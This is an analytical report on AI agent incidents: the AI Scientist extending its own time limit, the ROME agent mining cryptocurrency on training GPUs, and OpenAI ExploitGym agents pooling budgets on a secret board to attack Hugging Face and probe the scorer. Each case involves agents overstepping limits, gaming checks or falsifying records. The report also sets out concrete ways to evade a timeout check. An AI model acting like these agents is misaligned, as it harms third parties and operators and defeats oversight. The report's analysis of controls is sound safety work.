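In *The AI Scientist*, the blog post announcing the system, Sakana AI listed the first two incidents as "bloopers". The company wrote that the system had tried to modify "its own code" and had modified and launched "its own execution script". An Ars Technica article, *Research AI model unexpectedly modified its own code to extend runtime* (2024), spread this description, but the outlet seems to have revised the wording. The passage quoted on Slashdot describes the system as "modifying its own code", while the copy CIRICS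 reposted as *Research AI model unexpectedly attempts to modify its own code* has "attempting to modify its own experiment code".

The phrase "its own code" suggests the harness. Editing the harness would have weakened the agent's supervision, perhaps for every later experiment too, whereas the experiment script was the file the agent was supposed to edit.

In a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, a user called nostalgebraist makes the most detailed case that the time limit was in the experiment script. The screenshot shows an edit to experiment.py, while the released harness is a different file that Aider apparently couldn't change. The edited line compares the current time with a variable named og_t0, which also appears in the timing code of the released experiment scripts. The released prompts and code comments don't mention the time limit, let alone tell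 the model not to change it.

nostalgebraist acknowledges a gap in this account. The released experiment scripts contain no time limit, and the screenshots match none of the released logs. An earlier version of the script may have contained a time limit, or the model could have added it in a previous attempt, since its message proposed a way to handle timeouts.

In The Stack's *AI Scientist LLM goes rogue*, lead author Chris Lu said that the attempt to extend the limit was unsuccessful. This helps to narrow down the possibilities:

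| Where the limit and the edit were | Effect of changing two hours to four | Fit with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the experiment script | The next attempt could run for four hours | Fits the screenshot, but not so well with Lu's statement |
| Limit in the harness, edit in the script | None, because the harness would still stop the script after two hours | Fits the screenshot, the released code and Lu's statement |
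| Both in the harness | Later experiments could also run for four hours | Fits "its own execution script", but not the screenshot |

The second possibility is the most likely. Confirming it would require the original script, the harness from the same date and the full log of the run, none of which has been released.

The version published in Nature doesn't resolve the question. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report a timeout of 7,200 seconds per experiment. They also describe a newer mode in which the model writes the whole script and each step can run for at most an hour. In the main text and Methods, they don't mention the 2024 incidents, sandboxing, or the recommendation to isolate the agent's code, which was prominent in 2024. On safety, they say only that exploratory AI needs more research.

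### Written in the script or enforced from outside

Suppose the experiment script did enforce the limit, with a check like this:

```
if time.time() - og_t0 > 7200:
    sys.exit()
```

The script stops if more than 7,200 seconds have passed since og_t0, its start time. An agent with write access to this one file can get around the limit in three ways. It can raise the limit by replacing 7200 with 14400, make the count wrong by resetting og_t0 partway through, or work outside the limit by starting a second script that has no such check. The check can also fail when nobody has edited it, because a program that gets stuck elsewhere never reaches that line.

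A harness that stops the script from outside doesn't depend on any number in the script. If that happened in 2024, the harness enforced a limit that wasn't in the prompts, which is the reverse of how the budgets worked in Apple's experiments.

Aider couldn't edit the harness, but the agent could also change files through its experiment script, which could run any code the model wrote. With so little sandboxing, a script could probably have edited the harness file to change the timeout for the next launch. Nobody has reported that this happened.

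The relaunched script is another weak point, because stopping a program doesn't necessarily stop the programs it has started. A copy might keep running after the harness has ended the original. Running each experiment in a container, as Lu and colleagues recommended, would deal with both problems if the harness stayed outside the container and shut down everything in it when time ran out. An operator could also move the limit further away, for instance to a separate service.

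### A drive for compute or an ordinary fix

Mowshowitz saw a pattern in the three incidents: more compute, more storage and more copies of the system, all to write a science paper. He called this instrumental convergence, a term for the kind of resource-seeking that Omohundro predicted. Anders Sandberg, quoted in *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, was more cautious about the time limit and thought much depended on how well the system understood what it was trying to do.

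The AI Scientist probably understood little about the time limit. Chris Lu told The Stack that the system "was just trying to debug issues" and wasn't aware of the constraints. It must have learned that a limit existed when the first timeout message arrived. But programmers often raise timeouts that are too short, and the system had no sign that this one was a rule rather than a badly chosen setting.

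The other incidents are even weaker evidence of a drive. The model was told in its prompt that "we will run the command" for the experiment after each change, and that its change had to use the same command format. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could easily take this as an instruction to add the command to the script. The saved copies used a lot of storage but did nothing for the agent. Chris Lu also counted the system's use of Python alarms as a way around the limit, but a Python alarm normally interrupts a program after a set time, so the system could equally have been trying to finish before the limit.

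The same explanation fits a case where the model's edit was helpful. Lu and colleagues had forgotten to create a results folder in one experiment, and the model fixed the error in every successful run. The missing folder and the expired timer both caused errors that stopped the script, and the model had permission to edit the script.

Still, the system did extend the limit when it could have made the code faster instead. But a few striking examples from hundreds of runs can't establish a general tendency. Across three research areas and four models, 515 ideas passed the novelty check and 317 got through the experiments. Lu and colleagues don't report how many of the rest timed out, or how often the system responded to a timeout by shortening the run.

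An ordinary fix is therefore the better explanation. Another commenter compared the system to a junior engineer who raises a timeout to get a test to pass, but added that the motive may not matter if the agent removes the barrier either way. The immediate damage is the same, but the motive matters for prevention, because a sentence in the prompt might stop an agent that has misunderstood its task, but not one that is looking for compute.

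A written prohibition helps only if someone thinks to write it. Dharna and colleagues describe an AI controller for a fusion reactor that kept the plasma stable with magnetic coils intended for another purpose, which put mechanical strain on the reactor. No engineer would have used the coils that way, so nobody had ruled it out. The developers then removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it, which was safer than relying on it to avoid them.

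### How to tell them apart

A test would need to give an agent the same kind of script many times and change one condition at a time. The two explanations predict different behaviour:

| Condition | Ordinary fix | Drive for compute |
|---|---|---|
| The script finishes in time, but longer training would improve the result | The agent leaves the limit alone | It raises the limit without any error to prompt it |
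| An arbitrary setting unrelated to compute stops the script | It changes that setting as readily as a time limit | It changes time limits more readily |
| The prompt explains that the limit is fixed and why | It speeds up the code or reports the problem | It still tries to get more time |
| The limit is in a file that has nothing to do with the task | It keeps working on the experiment script | It looks for the file and edits it |

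No single row would be decisive. For instance, an agent that ignores an explicit rule may be determined to finish the task but have no general interest in compute. A preference for compute across several rows would be much harder to explain as debugging. Instrumental Choices varied its rules in a similar way, but it used simulated office tasks, and its agents knew about the shortcuts.

The harness should enforce the real limit throughout, so that the agent's edits can't give it more time. The testers would also need to record every timeout and what the agent did next, including in runs where it just made the code faster. These records are missing from the 2024 case.

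## ROME and the Hugging Face agents: compute used beyond the assigned task

The AI Scientist tried to get more time than its limit allowed. An agent can also use its permitted compute for something its operator never asked for, or combine its share with those of other agents. A team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba reported a case of unrequested use in 2025, and OpenAI had a case of agents combining their shares in July 2026. The published accounts of these two cases don't describe an agent raising its own allotment.

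### Mining on GPUs meant for training

*Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of ROME, an open-source model for agents that write code, run commands and use other tools over many turns. ROME has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. Its training included reinforcement learning, in which it earned rewards for completing tasks in a sandbox.

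Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to explore the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing huge numbers of calculations. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder, but the alerts kept returning at irregular times across several runs.

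The researchers compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed the agent starting the steps that caused the traffic. It had opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer. It had also mined cryptocurrency on GPUs that the team had provisioned, which took computing power away from training and raised costs. Neither action was requested in a prompt or required by the tasks.

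### What is known about the cause

The matching times and logs are good evidence that the agent's actions caused the traffic, but they don't show why it acted this way. In their account of the incident, Wang and colleagues don't say how many GPUs the agent used, for how long, or who would have received the money. It is also unclear whether the agent was allowed to use those GPUs for its own tasks. If the team had reserved them for updating the model's weights, the agent broke an access rule as well as misusing them.

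*Let It Flow* calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of using tools under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" usually means useful for reaching a goal, as in Omohundro's argument about resources. But mining would help an agent fix a bug only if the agent could spend the proceeds on something useful for the fix, and the researchers describe no such plan. The phrase therefore does little to explain the behaviour.

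Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* goes a little further and attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, which is thought to have encouraged the agent to explore. This is plausible, since an agent in training has to try different actions to find out which work. But it doesn't explain why the agent tried mining in particular, or did so more than once. The model might, for instance, have copied commands from its training text.

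The team could test the press explanation by giving the same tasks to a version of ROME from before reinforcement learning. If that version also mined, exploration during reinforcement learning couldn't be the whole cause. The team could also check whether episodes with mining earned more reward than other attempts at the same tasks. If they didn't, it would be unclear why training would reinforce mining.

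### Quantity and purpose

Suppose an operator gives an agent 80 GPU-hours to train a model, and the agent spends 60 on training and 20 on mining. The meter correctly records 80. If the operator cuts the quota to 60 and the agent still spends a quarter of it on mining, mining falls by 5 hours to 15, while training falls by 15 hours to 45.

The quota is still useful because it limits the financial loss. At $1.50 per GPU-hour, an agent with a quota of 80 GPU-hours can waste at most $120. Other harms, such as the legal and reputational risks that Wang and colleagues mention, don't depend on the number of hours. An unauthorized outside connection can be dangerous even if it uses almost no computing power.

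A more accurate meter wouldn't help, since the count was never wrong. The operator has to check what the GPUs are doing, and there are several ways to do this:

- The scheduler can accept only approved programs. This works well for routine jobs, but it's hard to apply to an agent whose job is to write new programs.
- The operator can give the agent a service that trains specified models instead of direct access to a GPU, much as RSIGym does. The agent could then still train a model for the wrong purpose, but it couldn't easily run mining software.
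- The operator can compare GPU time with results. If 80 hours normally produce 8,000 training steps and the agent reports 6,000, a quarter of the time is missing. Inefficient code could cause the same gap.
- A firewall can watch for traffic that the task doesn't need. This caught ROME because miners normally communicate with other computers to get paid. It wouldn't catch an agent that quietly trained a second model on the same machine.

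All of these require some idea of what the assigned work should look like, whereas a quota doesn't. Wang and colleagues also made new training data in which ordinary tasks contained security traps, with examples of agents completing them safely. Training on this data may make misuse less likely, but it doesn't enforce anything when the agent runs.

### Separate runs that worked together

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must use a specified flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in parallel and meant each to work alone.

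*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what happened next. The three investigated on behalf of METR, with help from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most hoped to learn how ExploitGym scored its tasks. An internal research model ran about 95% of the agents involved in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest.

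Many of the agents had tasks they probably couldn't complete. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents rarely gave up, so they had a reason to look for help, and they often had plenty of budget left to do so.

### How the agents used their budgets

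Many agents ran for several days. Each run had its own budget, and the sizes varied. OpenAI had the exact amounts removed from the published investigation, but the agents' messages show that they discussed how much they had left and divided up work accordingly.

About ten hours after one agent started the main board, a second agent with the same task arrived with much more budget left. The first agent sent it a file of notes so it could take over the research. The second agent then sent hundreds of assignments to others, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it.

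Some experiments could crash an agent's run or make its task impossible to complete, and some gave results only after the run had ended, when only other agents could benefit. For these experiments, the organizing agent appointed recruiters to find volunteers who were nearly out of budget. These agents had less to lose, and many also believed they would fail anyway because they had already obtained their flag by an improper route.

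Not all of them agreed readily. One promised to run an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours, and another agent pressed it to keep its word. A third agent deleted its own experiment minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high. But Wijk and colleagues also found that others had persuaded an agent with a very large remaining budget to end its run early. They found this case late and could not determine how the experiment went.

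There is little evidence that budgets ended the attack. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, because so many stopped together and none had discussed a shared time when their budgets would run out. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day.

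### Why a cap on each run doesn't cap the group

The real budgets are secret, so this example assumes that each of 1,200 agents has ten hours. If the agents are isolated, each can spend at most ten hours on a problem, and many will repeat the same first steps. If they share their work, they have 12,000 hours between them, and 8,400 remain even if each agent spends three hours reading and writing messages.

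In general, n runs capped at c hours each can use up to n × c hours in total, so halving c and doubling n leaves that maximum unchanged. This differs from the earlier $500 budget example, where parallel jobs overspent, because here every run can stay within its own limit and every meter can be accurate.

Sharing can matter even more when a job has several difficult steps. Suppose an attack has three steps, and each agent gets one try at each step with a 1% chance of success:

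| | Chance that at least one agent completes all three steps |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0.0001% |
| 1,200 isolated agents | About 0.12% |
| 1,200 agents that share each success | More than 99.99% |

An isolated agent has to succeed at three steps in a row, and its chance of doing so is 0.01³, or one in a million. When agents share, only one of the 1,200 has to succeed at the first step, and then all of them can try the second. The chance that all 1,200 fail at a given step is 0.99^1200, about six in a million. Real agents would gain less, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and these agents sometimes duplicated or overwrote each other's work.

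The attack followed a similar pattern. One agent found a way to get data from Hugging Face's servers, another reproduced it and posted the method, and hundreds switched to the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability, even a very long-lived one, probably couldn't have reached, though they acknowledge that this is hard to know without further experiments.

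Sharing also extends the longest chain of dependent steps. If an agent leaves good notes, its successor can continue from where it stopped, so fifty consecutive ten-hour runs could do up to 500 hours of sequential work. OpenAI unintentionally added to the pool when it launched more agents on July 10 and 11, many of which found the board.

A cap on the whole experiment would limit the bill but might not have prevented any of this. If OpenAI had planned 20,000 runs of ten hours each, the cap would have had to allow 200,000 hours. The 1,200 agents on the board would have needed 12,000 hours, or 6% of that. A per-run cap limits how much work goes into one problem only if the runs are separate.

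Smaller budgets might still have helped. OpenAI reports that agents using very large amounts of reasoning drove the incident. The agent that started the main board had worked for at least seven hours before posting its first message, so a shorter run might have ended before then. But other agents had set up a less popular board about five hours earlier.

The agents also ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI's budgets couldn't meter work on those machines. The agents seem to have wanted the servers more for access and data than for computing power, but agents that did want computing power could have used the same access.

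### How far the investigation reaches

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, most extremely long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although the model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. The figure of 700 attackers comes from this kind of automated classification. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified, though as far as the investigators could tell, only in small tests.

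The investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages from the board to an agent or script in their transcripts, though they had to infer the source of a few. But OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board, so the data can't show how those agents' budgets differed from those of the many thousands that never found it. Because of this selection and OpenAI's redactions, nobody outside the company can work out how much computing the group pooled or what size of budget would have prevented it. OpenAI also limited the investigation to events up to July 13, although its agents compromised more of its own systems until July 19.

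### Different controls for the two problems

ROME put resources to another use within an allotment, and the OpenAI agents combined allotments that were supposed to be separate. The same control can work well against one and hardly at all against the other:

| Control | One agent mining on assigned GPUs | Many agents pooling their runs |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller quota for each run | Reduces mining, but also the assigned work | Shrinks the pool, unless the operator starts more runs |
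| A cap on the whole experiment | Limits the total loss | Little effect if the pool is a small part of the planned total |
| Only approved programs on GPUs | Stops it if approval is strict | Little effect on agents that share notes and reasoning |
| No communication between runs | Little effect, since one agent can mine alone | Stops it |

The OpenAI agents also departed from their assigned purpose. They were supposed to exploit one program through one flaw, but they spent days studying the scorer and attacking Hugging Face. This work didn't improve their scores, because OpenAI's scorer never ran the check they were trying to defeat. Better isolation would have stopped the agents from sharing discoveries, but a single agent could still have attacked Hugging Face if it had found a way onto the internet.

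On June 27, during an earlier ExploitGym evaluation, OpenAI's responders linked an alert to agents using an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI now plans to isolate agents more strongly, which makes pooling harder, and to monitor their reasoning more, which could reveal when they have left their assigned task.
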